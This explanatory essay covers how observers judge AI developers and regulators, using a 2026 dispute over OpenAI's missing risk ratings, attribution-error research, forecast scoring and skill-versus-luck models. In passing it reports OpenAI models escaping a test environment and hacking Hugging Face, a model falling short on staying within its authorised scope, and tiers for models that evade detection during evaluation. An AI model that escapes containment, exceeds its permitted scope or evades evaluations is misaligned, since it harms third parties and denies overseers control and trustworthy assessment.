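# Judging the Competence and Intentions of AI Developers and Regulators

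## What does it mean to judge an AI developer's or regulator's competence and intentions?

Judging an AI developer or regulator means forming a view of what it can do, how well it acts and what it is trying to achieve, usually from outside and on partial evidence. An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Regulators, in a broad sense, include the legislatures that write rules for such companies, the agencies that enforce the rules and the government institutes that test models. Governments rely on these judgements when they decide whether to race a rival or bargain with it, as do investors when they value shares and citizens when they decide how far to trust a company's safety promises.

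Capability is what an actor can do with the people, money, chips and knowledge it has. Competence is how well the actor chooses and carries out actions that serve its own goals, given that capability. A rich laboratory may manage its work badly, and a small agency may do excellent work but lack the staff to finish it. Intention is what the actor is trying to bring about, including what it would do under conditions that have not yet arisen. Outsiders mostly see conduct, and capability, competence and intention can often explain a single piece of conduct equally well.

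### A release without its risk ratings

A dispute that surfaced in September 2026 illustrates this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of that year, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet this requirement. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets out risk tiers from 1 to 3 for every category except manipulation.

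In the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier in any category. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

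It is unclear whether OpenAI broke a promise. In the framework, OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release) or in other reporting. It did not clearly promise to publish the tier numbers, and it said it would estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A court could interpret that wording as requiring OpenAI to publish the numbers or as leaving it free not to.

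If the tiers should have been there, lack of capability may explain why those for loss of control were missing, but not those for cyber offence. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to rate a model for loss of control. OpenAI described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and said it was in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, which is hard to establish through evaluations. For cyber offence, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's launch, rated the model Critical under the company's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's description of that level (finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step) is very close to the new framework's tier 3, so the company had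 already done most of the work for a tier rating that it left out.

Poor competence explains the cyber gap better. OpenAI was running two overlapping frameworks with different definitions, and the staff who write system cards may simply have kept to the older template. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as people intend. It covers a honeypot test, which offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave, and six days after publication OpenAI added a discussion of the limits of its monitoring. Much of this bears on loss of control, so the company may have covered the substance without presenting it in the required form. There had also been an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that critics understood OpenAI to be arguing that the criteria in its own policy were ambiguous, and that the Midas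 Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. A company that meets the same difficulty twice in a year either has been slow to learn or finds vague wording useful, and the second would be a fault in its intentions.

On a hostile reading, OpenAI chose not to publish a loss-of-control rating for Astra because one would have been unwelcome so soon after July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and because a $1 million fine is small for a company of its size. Two facts count against this reading. The June release had no tiers either, and it came before the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, which it had once opposed. A company that plans to flout a law has little reason to ask for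 a stronger one, unless it expects the request to earn goodwill and change nothing.

Evidence is scarce, and judgments of competence and intentions also depend on each other. Competence means serving one's own goals, so nobody can call the omission a blunder without assuming what OpenAI wanted. If it wanted to comply, it did poorly by leaving out a few lines of text and drawing a legal complaint. If it wanted to keep a bad rating out of the news, it largely succeeded until September. Inferring the company's aim from the omission, in turn, requires assuming that it knew what it was doing.

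OpenAI's later conduct can help show why it left out the ratings. If measurement was the obstacle, the cyber and weapons tiers should appear in the next system cards, with the loss-of-control tier following later. If someone forgot or misread the duty, all of them should appear soon after the complaint. If OpenAI is avoiding the ratings, it is likely to keep leaving them out until somebody compels publication, or to reword the commitment. Outsiders would probably notice a rewording, because the company has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update.

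### Who judges, and from what evidence

Intelligence agencies judge foreign developers and governments on behalf of political and military leaders. They can use intercepted messages, satellite images and informants, which no other judge has. Their estimates usually stay secret for years, so outsiders can seldom check how accurate they were.

Enforcement agencies can compel evidence. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face hack, not the missing tiers. The suit rests on a judgement of intention, since the state alleged that OpenAI had acted "knowingly" (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).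 Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state explained the hack by OpenAI's character and OpenAI explained it by circumstances, as psychologists would expect of an observer and an actor. Neither side is neutral, and no court had tested the complaint's claims when Bonta filed it.

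Think-tank analysts write for legislators and the public, and work mostly from published documents. Reviewers who grade companies do too, but they often go on to infer motives. *OpenAI Report Card*, for example, grades OpenAI's conduct since its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI had a year to add a director to its nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The reviewers thought the timing looked like a "PR move" in the uproar over the hack. It may have been, but an ordinary search that ended a few weeks early would have produced the same date.

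Experts who agree on the facts can draw different conclusions from them. In late September OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks but fell short on staying within its authorised scope. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called the decision a welcome sign that OpenAI took safety seriously, while Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge took it to show how much more the company had to do. Both can be right, because Cohn was mainly judging OpenAI's intentions and Neff mainly its results.

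Forecasters estimate the probability that a precisely worded event will happen by a fixed date. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Forecasters and traders both rely mainly on public information. Their advantage over most other judges is that anyone can later compare their probabilities with what happened.

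Investors judge for their own profit. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, more than 1,000 signatories had published a statement on the risks the company was taking. (The Center for AI Safety led that statement and also publishes the AISN newsletter, so its account is not disinterested.) The buyers were asking about earnings, so a high share price does not settle the signatories' question about harm. Investors do get one unusual document, the prospectus. According to KBC, Reuters had seen a draft in which Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence of what the managers believe.

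Developers judge themselves and each other. They know the most about their own models, but they also have the most at stake in the judgment. Outsiders therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that an actor with other intentions would give up too much by imitating. After its share offering, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Only the company knows how costly they were, because a six-week delay matters much less if the model was not ready to train.

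The bodies being judged vary as much as the judges do. Frontier developers, the companies training the most advanced models, attract most of the attention. Government safety institutes test those models, and the UK's AI Security Institute does so on a voluntary basis. If an institute misses a dangerous behaviour, the cause may be a lack of access rather than a lack of skill. An enforcement agency that sues over a hack but not over the missing tiers may be short of staff, think the case is weak, or want to avoid the conflict.

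Legislatures are even harder to judge, because hundreds of members with different aims vote on one text. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier models. Under California's law, companies choose their own rules and must then follow them. A critic could attribute that design to lawmakers' limited technical knowledge, careless drafting, or a wish to spare an industry that had brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, by one count in the Los Angeles Times.

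### Measuring the errors

Systematic error, or bias, is error that points in the same direction on average across many judgements. Noise is scatter, with no consistent direction, among judgements that should agree. To measure either, an analyst has to state a probability and wait for the outcome.

Take an analyst who considers ten separate claims that a company will break a promise, and gives each a probability of 70%. Four of the ten promises are broken. The average forecast was 70% and the actual frequency was 40%, so the signed error is +30 percentage points: the analyst was too suspicious. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

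Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Each broken promise contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each kept promise contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The score is (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Saying 40% every time would have scored 0.24. The analyst also did worse than someone who said 50% every time, which takes no knowledge and would have scored 0.25.

When a forecaster gives the same probability f every time and the event happens in a share b of cases, the score is (f − b)² + b(1 − b), which here is 0.09 + 0.24. The 0.09 comes from the forecaster's bias, and the 0.24 will remain until the forecaster can tell which promises will break.

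Noise can make forecasts as inaccurate as bias does. Suppose the ten claims look alike on all the evidence, but a second analyst gives 10% to five of them and 70% to the other five, depending on mood. Two promises in each group are broken. The average forecast now equals the true frequency of 40%, so the signed error is zero, but the Brier score is again 0.33. Averaging the forecasts of several independent analysts would reduce this kind of error, but it would not reduce the first analyst's kind if they all shared the same suspicion.

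Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. Neither analyst was calibrated on these ten cases. The second's probabilities were not too high or too low overall, but things given a 10% chance happened 40% of the time. Ten cases are few, though. If every promise really had a 70% chance of breaking, independently of the others, four or fewer would still break about one time in twenty. Promises by a single company also tend to be kept or broken together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

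The 40% forecast relied on hindsight. Beforehand, an analyst can use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a class of similar cases. Choosing the class is difficult. When Forlini's article appeared, none of OpenAI's three releases since May 2026 had carried risk tiers, which gives one base rate for whether the next release will. The record of all companies with a legally binding framework might give a different rate, and a public complaint could by itself change the odds. The wording of the question also matters, because "Will OpenAI break its promise?" may need a judge to settle, while "Will OpenAI publish the tiers?" has a clear answer. Any scheme for scoring such forecasts has to deal with this problem.

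### Why the errors matter in a race

Overestimating a rival can start a needless race. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles, and they pressed for a rapid build-up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* reports that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted four such Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. The build-up hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. Missiles can be counted, but the article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake, and that faked advances could lead other countries to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be unachievable.

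Underrating a rival leaves a state or firm unprepared, since defences take time to build. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concedes this risk in the case of the American atomic bomb project. The project's scientists feared a German bomb, although Germany had decided in June 1942 not to sprint for one. The article says they were right to press ahead, given what they knew that year. If they had wrongly assumed Germany was weak, Hitler might have had the only bomb. Whether it is worse to overrate or underrate a rival depends on what the rival would do with a lead, so an estimate of its capability also needs an estimate of its intentions.

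Misjudging a rival's intentions can also destroy an agreement that both sides want. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for government support in coordinating a treaty with China to slow AI development. Imagine two governments that each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 3. A government that races gains 2 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains 0. If a government thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 3p from slowing down, so it should do so only if p is above two-thirds. Suppose the true probability is 80%, but analysts on both sides lean towards suspicion and report 60%. Both governments race, and each gains 2 when it could have gained 3. A government can also trust too much. If it believes the probability is 80% when it is really 50%, it slows down and can expect only 1.5, less than the 2 it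 would gain by racing. When the probability is close to two-thirds, noise alone can decide whether a government races, because the advice depends on which analyst happened to write it.

Role-playing games provide some evidence that these intentions are hard to read. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, run between 2020 and 2024, in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. Players running companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Even after agreeing to slow down, players found it hard to trust each other and often deceived each other. The findings are the facilitators' own recollections, and the players had no real companies at stake. The results may reflect the suspicion people already expect of AI developers more than how developers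 actually behave.

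## What mistakes do people make when they explain what others do?

Psychologists divide explanations of behaviour into dispositional ones, which point to the actor's character, skill or aims, and situational ones, which point to the pressures, constraints and information the actor faced. "OpenAI left out its risk ratings because it is evasive" is a dispositional explanation, while "because nobody can yet measure loss of control" is a situational one. The fundamental attribution error is giving too much weight to disposition when explaining what others do. Part of the case that people make this error has held up very well, and part has not. Research on hostile groups and on foreign policy has identified other errors, some of which lead people to give disposition too little weight.

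### Essays written to order

The standard demonstration is in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), which reports three experiments with students at Duke University. In the first, 51 students read a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they believed another student had written in a politics exam. The exam question required the writer to criticise Castro, required the writer to defend him, or left the choice open. Each reader then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely hostile to Castro) to 70 (extremely favourable). Readers judged students who had defended Castro on instruction to be much friendlier to him than students who had attacked him on instruction, even though an essay written to order should reveal little about its writer's views.

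Perhaps some readers had missed the instruction or doubted the story about the exam. In the second experiment, Jones and Harris presented the essays as opening speeches for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they reject. The readers' average estimates were as follows.

| | Pro-Castro speech | Anti-Castro speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 57.67 | 22.89 | 34.78 |
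| Team adviser chose the side | 41.33 | 23.74 | 17.59 |

The gap between the views readers attributed to pro-Castro and anti-Castro speechwriters halved when an adviser had picked the side, but it should have nearly disappeared. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech understood that the writer had little choice, rating the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Readers who had just had to write an assigned speech themselves also made the mistake of treating the speech as evidence of the writer's own views.

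An assigned speech is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose that 20% of students favour Castro and that, when told to defend him, all of his supporters and 90% of his opponents do so. Supporters then make up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%, of those who give the speech, so the speech should raise a reader's estimate that the speaker favours Castro only from 20% to 22%. If students instead choose which side to take, and 95% of supporters but only 5% of opponents speak in Castro's favour, the share of supporters rises to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%. An act is informative about an actor only if different kinds of actors would do it at different rates. California's law requires careful and careless large developers alike to publish a safety framework, so the mere fact that a developer has published one is almost no evidence of whether it is careful.

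Critics argued in 2015 that these readers seemed biased only because psychologists judged them against an unrealistic assumption, that the situation fully determines what people do. People can sometimes refuse real instructions, so an assigned speech is some evidence of its writer's views. In the example above, though, the speech would justify even a 50% estimate that its writer supported Castro only if at least three-quarters of Castro's opponents refused to write one.

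Jones and Harris also worried that a fluent speech might show that the speaker already knew the arguments, and so perhaps believed them. In their third experiment, students heard recorded speeches for or against racial segregation, and the recording made clear that the speaker had received a list of arguments from newspaper letters. Listeners still inferred the speaker's attitude from the side he took, whether or not he had chosen it.

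*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) found the same result when it repeated a later version of the experiment with a much larger sample of 7,197 people. Participants read a student's essay on the death penalty and then learned that the student had not chosen which side to argue. They still estimated the student's own view, on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), at an average of 10.98 when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against. The difference was 1.82 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. The more persuasive participants found the essay, the more they assumed its writer believed it. Several other published effects disappeared in the same project, including the apparent effect of a hard-to-read font in making people reason more carefully.

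Readers' estimates of the writer's opinion also varied most when the act and the situation pointed in different directions. For the pro-Castro speech in the debate experiment, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 4.6 points when the writer had chosen the side and 11.6 when the adviser had. Some readers mostly trusted the speech and others mostly discounted it. They seem to have relied on their own opinions, since among seven readers of the assigned speech, the correlation between a reader's view of Castro and the view the reader attributed to the writer was 0.93. That is a very small sample, and the correlation vanished among readers who had first written an assigned speech themselves. But if the pattern is real, judgements of an AI company's ambiguous conduct will be noisy as well as biased, and each will depend heavily on the observer's prior opinion of the company.

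Some of the debaters in the experiment appeared to disobey by giving a balanced speech when told to argue one side. Readers inferred that these debaters privately leaned the other way, which makes sense, because people reveal more when they depart from what their situation demands than when they comply. Readers had noticed the orders, then, but they still gave them too little weight. They rated a debater who gave a balanced speech after orders to praise Castro as more favourable to him (33.00) than one who followed orders to attack him (23.74).

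### Which part of the claim survives

The psychologist Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" in 1977 and argued that the error was a foundation of social psychology. Jones himself found the phrase "overly provocative and somewhat misleading". It covers two claims. The first, which the essay experiments tested, is that observers infer too much about a person's lasting attitudes or character from what that person does under constraint. The second is that observers generally prefer to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances. In 1971, Jones and Richard Nisbett had proposed a version of the second claim that became equally famous, that people explain their own acts by the situation while outside observers explain the same acts by the actor's disposition.

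Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles found little evidence for the actor–observer asymmetry. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, and was zero after correcting for possible publication bias. For decades, textbooks had included a handful of supportive studies and left out many that found no effect or the opposite one.

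Although the average was zero, the asymmetry appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. Actors tend to point to circumstances when something goes wrong, while observers point to character, but actors are readier than observers to credit themselves when something goes well. California's attorney general and OpenAI followed the expected pattern in their dispute over the Hugging Face hack, which was a harmful event. If OpenAI's agents had done something admirable, OpenAI, rather than the attorney general, would probably have pointed to the company's culture.

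Malle's meta-analysis is evidence against the claim that observers generally prefer to explain behaviour by character, but not against the claim that they read too much into constrained behaviour. The second mistake is better documented, and an analyst makes it when they infer a company's values from a document that the law forced it to publish.

Malle and colleagues also argue that the split between person and situation poorly describes how people explain deliberate acts. People usually give the actor's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the actor decided. Sometimes they cite background factors that shaped those reasons. If Kim does not vote, "she thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives her reason. "She is lazy" and "her whole family is apolitical" are background, because Kim did not base her decision on them. Across six studies, the researchers again found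 no sign of the classic asymmetry, but actors gave more reasons and less background than observers did. Actors also cited beliefs more often, relative to desires, than observers did.

These differences appear in disputes over AI companies. A company explaining missing risk ratings might say that the measurements are not ready, which is a belief. A critic might say that the company wanted to avoid bad headlines, which is a desire, or that it has a culture of haste, which is background. All three can be true, but an outsider learns more from beliefs about which options the company considered and rejected, and so about what it might do if the facts changed. An analyst who hears only the critic's account learns little about whether better measurements would lead the company to publish. But the company may also have chosen its explanation partly to make a good impression, a motive that Malle and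 colleagues found helps to produce some of these differences.

### Rivals and enemies

People judge opponents more harshly than strangers. In 1979 Thomas Pettigrew used the term "ultimate attribution error" for people's tendency to attribute another group's bad acts to its character and explain away its good ones, while doing the opposite for their own group. In one of the studies he relied on, from 1974, Hindu participants in southern India tended to attribute undesirable acts to circumstances when fellow Hindus committed them and to character when Muslims did. In another, white American participants who saw one person give another an ambiguous shove were more likely to attribute it to a violent disposition when the person who shoved was black.

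Pettigrew listed four ways of explaining away an opponent's success: the successful person is an exception, had luck or a special advantage, tried unusually hard, or benefited from the situation. Any of these explanations can be correct, so the error lies in applying them to only one side. Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found limited support for Pettigrew's theory as a whole. The best-supported parts were that people attribute good acts to internal causes more readily for their own group, and bad acts less readily, and that they attribute an opposing group's failures to lack of ability and explain away its successes. This last pattern predicts that observers will underrate a rival's competence.

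In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014), Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges asked American Democrats and Republicans, and Israelis and Palestinians, why each side took part in their conflict. Participants tended to say that their own side acted more from love of its members than from hatred of the other side, and that the other side acted more from hatred. When both sides say this, at least one must be wrong. The study cannot show which, because it had no independent measure of the real motives, and people may overrate their own side's motives as much as they underrate the other's.

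In the last of their five studies, the researchers offered some Democrats and Republicans money for judging the opposing party's motives accurately. This reduced the asymmetry, so part of the original gap probably reflected a show of loyalty or a lack of effort rather than a settled belief about the opponent. Pundits and politicians gain nothing from judging rival AI developers' motives accurately and may gain something from being harsh, so their statements may be more hostile than the estimates they would give if they were paid for accuracy.

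### Seeing governments as single minds

Observers often forget that a government or a company is made up of many people. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments commonly see other governments as more centralised, better coordinated and more deliberate than they are. Outsiders see what a state does, but rarely the arguments, confusion and disobedience that came before, so they mistake accidents and the acts of subordinates for parts of a plan. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. To officials in Washington, it looked like a decision by the Kremlin to escalate.

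Jervis also argued that decision-makers overestimate their importance in other states' calculations. They credit their own policy when a rival does what they wanted, but when it does something harmful, they blame the rival's internal hostility and overlook the possibility that it was responding to them. A government that makes both mistakes will wrongly conclude that its threats work and its provocations have no effect.

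His evidence came mainly from diplomatic history, supported by laboratory psychology. Historical cases can show that leaders have made these mistakes and how they came to make them, but not how often, since historians write more about crises that went wrong than about correct judgements that drew little attention. States do sometimes have coordinated hostile plans. A rule of always suspecting muddle rather than a plan would have misled observers in the summer of 1941, when Germany had spent months preparing to invade the Soviet Union.

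Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that the other side reasons as one's own side would. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, gave an example in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In 1977 American agencies saw what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear bomb would be useful. The South African government saw its interests differently and later built six bombs.

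In this case, mirror-imaging made analysts underrate a threat, but it can also make people overrate one. It may have done so for American atomic scientists, if their fear of a German bomb came partly from projecting their own priorities onto German physicists. The direction of the error depends on what the observer's own side wants. Staff within one agency share a viewpoint, so their errors can be systematic, while errors across many agencies in different countries may look like noise.

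### Do the errors favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that the known psychological biases make leaders too receptive to advisers who favour confrontation. The fundamental attribution error makes a rival's defensive moves look aggressive. Excessive optimism and an illusion of control make a war look winnable. People also devalue an offer simply because an opponent made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews thought less of a peace plan drafted by their own government when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians.

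Leaders who are losing a conflict may keep fighting because people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Kahneman and Renshon asked readers to choose between losing $890 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most people choose the gamble, even though its average loss is slightly larger, at $900.

Kahneman and Renshon accepted that hawks are sometimes right, and noted that British doves were on the wrong side in the 1930s. Dominic Johnson went further in *Strategic Instincts* (2020) and argued that biases can help states. In his account, British leaders before the war showed too little of the fundamental attribution error. They attributed Hitler's demands to Germany's circumstances when they should have attributed them to Hitler himself. A bias towards suspicion can therefore produce a correct answer when the opponent is dangerous,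 but that does not help a leader who does not yet know whether the opponent is dangerous.

Others doubted that individuals' biases would survive discussion in a cabinet or committee. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in large experiments on group decisions, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). The groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not one member was in charge, and diverse groups did little better than uniform ones. Kahneman and Renshon's choice of biases is a harder problem for their argument. Mirror-imaging can favour doves when a peaceful government projects its wishes onto an aggressive one, and a preference for the status quo can discourage leaders from starting a war. A list of biases doesn't show how strong each one is in real decisions, so nobody can tell from it whether the biases favour hawks or doves overall.

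### Leaders and their intelligence agencies

Leaders and intelligence agencies look at different evidence even when they face the same adversary. Keren Yarhi-Milo compared them in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) in three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. Scholars of international relations had often assumed that observers infer an adversary's intentions from costly signals, such as withdrawing troops or signing a binding treaty. Yarhi-Milo found that neither leaders nor intelligence agencies did so consistently.

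Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side, and on their existing beliefs about how adversaries behave. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on military capabilities. Yarhi-Milo explains the difference by what each group finds credible and what it is equipped to do. Personal meetings are memorable, and politicians tend to trust their ability to read people. Agencies have large staffs who count weapons and track the totals over time, so they tend to infer an adversary's aims from what they know how to measure.

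She mainly asked what people attended to, not who turned out to be right. The cases suggest that personal impressions can make people too trusting or too suspicious, but can also be accurate. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that the Soviet leader really wanted change. American intelligence agencies kept stressing Soviet military strength in their estimates, but Reagan's view proved closer to the truth. Counting weapons is flawed in a more predictable way, because arsenals change slowly. An agency that infers intentions from them will be late to notice when an adversary's intentions change, for better or worse.

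### Predictions for observers of AI developers

These studies dealt with students, voters and states, so applying their findings to AI developers is an extrapolation, but it yields predictions that analysts can check. The table gives the explanation that an observer making each error would tend to offer.

| Error | A rival laboratory releases an excellent model | A rival laboratory's model causes harm |
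|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | Its researchers are brilliant | Its managers are reckless |
| Ultimate attribution error | It copied, was lucky or had state help | It is incompetent or malicious |
| Motive attribution asymmetry | It wants to dominate us | It wants to hurt us |
| Seeing too much central control | The release was part of a long-term plan | Somebody at the top ordered or allowed it |
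| Mirror-imaging | It works much as we do | The cause is whatever would have caused it here |

The fundamental and ultimate attribution errors have opposite effects on how people judge a rival's success. An American observer making the fundamental attribution error would credit a strong Chinese model to its makers' skill, overlook cheap electricity or government support, and overrate the laboratory. An observer making the ultimate attribution error would explain the success away and underrate the laboratory. Comparing the observer's explanations for Chinese and American successes can show which error is involved. If the observer attributes equally good American models to talent and Chinese models to copying, without stronger evidence of copying in the Chinese cases, the observer is applying the double standard of the ultimate attribution error. An observer who overrates everyone's skill is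 making the fundamental attribution error.

After a harmful incident involving a rival, the ultimate attribution error and the belief in central control lead to conflicting judgments of the rival's competence. People who think its engineers are inept will expect more accidents, while those who think its leaders control everything will doubt that the incident was an accident and treat it as evidence of intention.

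Mirror-imaging and the motive attribution asymmetry sometimes lead to the same prediction and sometimes to different ones. An official whose government is racing to build advanced AI will expect a rival to race, whichever error they make. An official whose government would slow down if others did will expect the rival to be equally willing if they make the first error, and hostile if they make the second. Observers in cautious governments should therefore disagree more about a rival's intentions than observers in governments that are already racing. If the two errors are equally common among observers in cautious governments, their average forecast may look unbiased even though hardly any individual forecast is sound.

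Yarhi-Milo's findings also imply that people in different professions will rely on different evidence. Ministers and investors who meet chief executives will give weight to whether Sam Altman or Dario Amodei seemed sincere, while analysts in government agencies will give weight to counts of chips and data centres. Unlike most of Chamberlain's or Reagan's counterparts, the executives meet investors as part of their job and have had much practice at seeming sincere. A chip count is harder to fake, but a laboratory needs much the same chips to sell a chatbot as to seek a decisive military advantage, so the count is better evidence of the laboratory's capabilities than of its intentions.

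## How much do success and failure reveal about skill?

An AI developer's results depend on luck as well as skill. A training run can fail for reasons nobody foresaw, a rival can release a better model in the same week, and a chatbot can become popular for reasons that have little to do with its quality. When luck plays a large part, a single result is weak evidence of skill, yet observers often assume that a laboratory whose model tops the rankings is well run and that one whose model disappoints is not.

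### Separating skill from luck

Statisticians often use a simple model, in which every quantity is a distance from the average developer:

result = skill + luck

The best estimate of a developer's skill is then:

estimated skill = reliability × result

reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Variance measures how far a quantity spreads around its average. If developers differ greatly in skill and luck hardly matters, reliability is close to 1 and an observer can judge skill directly from results. If developers are nearly equal in skill and luck matters a lot, reliability is close to 0.

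Suppose that skill has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 3, so that reliability is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. If a developer's release lands 4 units above average, we would estimate that its skill is 1 unit above average and expect its next release to land about 1 unit above. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, there is a 12% chance that this developer is less skilled than average. If the developer instead makes four releases that average 4 units above, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the variance of the average luck falls to 3/4. Reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 4/7, and the estimate of skill rises to about 2.3 units above average.

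An observer who took the single release at face value would overrate this developer by 3 units, and would underrate a developer whose release landed 4 units below average by the same amount. These errors cancel across all developers, so they create no overall bias towards praise or blame. But observers who look mainly at winners, as readers of business magazines do, will overrate the developers they see on average.

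In the model, luck is independent from one release to the next, but for AI developers it probably isn't. One fortunate hire or early supply of chips can help several releases in a row. If 2 of the 3 units of luck variance come from something that all four releases share, averaging reduces only the remaining unit, from 1 to 0.25. Reliability is then 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.25), or about 0.31, and the estimate of skill is 1.2 instead of 2.3. More releases with the same average could not raise the estimate above about 1.33.

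Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, points out that a firm that has a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. A popular chatbot brings in money for chips and attracts better engineers, so early luck can make a company more capable later. The model also assumes that skill stays constant and that outsiders see every result. In practice, senior researchers move between laboratories, and companies can quietly drop an AI model that turns out badly.

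Competition can also make results less informative. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes James March's 1977 study of the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. Those who had survived several rounds of selection were all capable, and differed so little that their later promotions and dismissals looked almost random. Investors and recruits have selected the leading AI laboratories in a similar way. If this selection had reduced the variance of skill among the laboratories from 1 to 0.2, and the variance of luck had stayed the same, the reliability of a single release would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.06.

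### Judging decisions by how they turned out

People do not discount luck as the model requires. They show outcome bias, which means they judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated this in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but which kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the odds in both cases, so they learned nothing new about the decision from his death.

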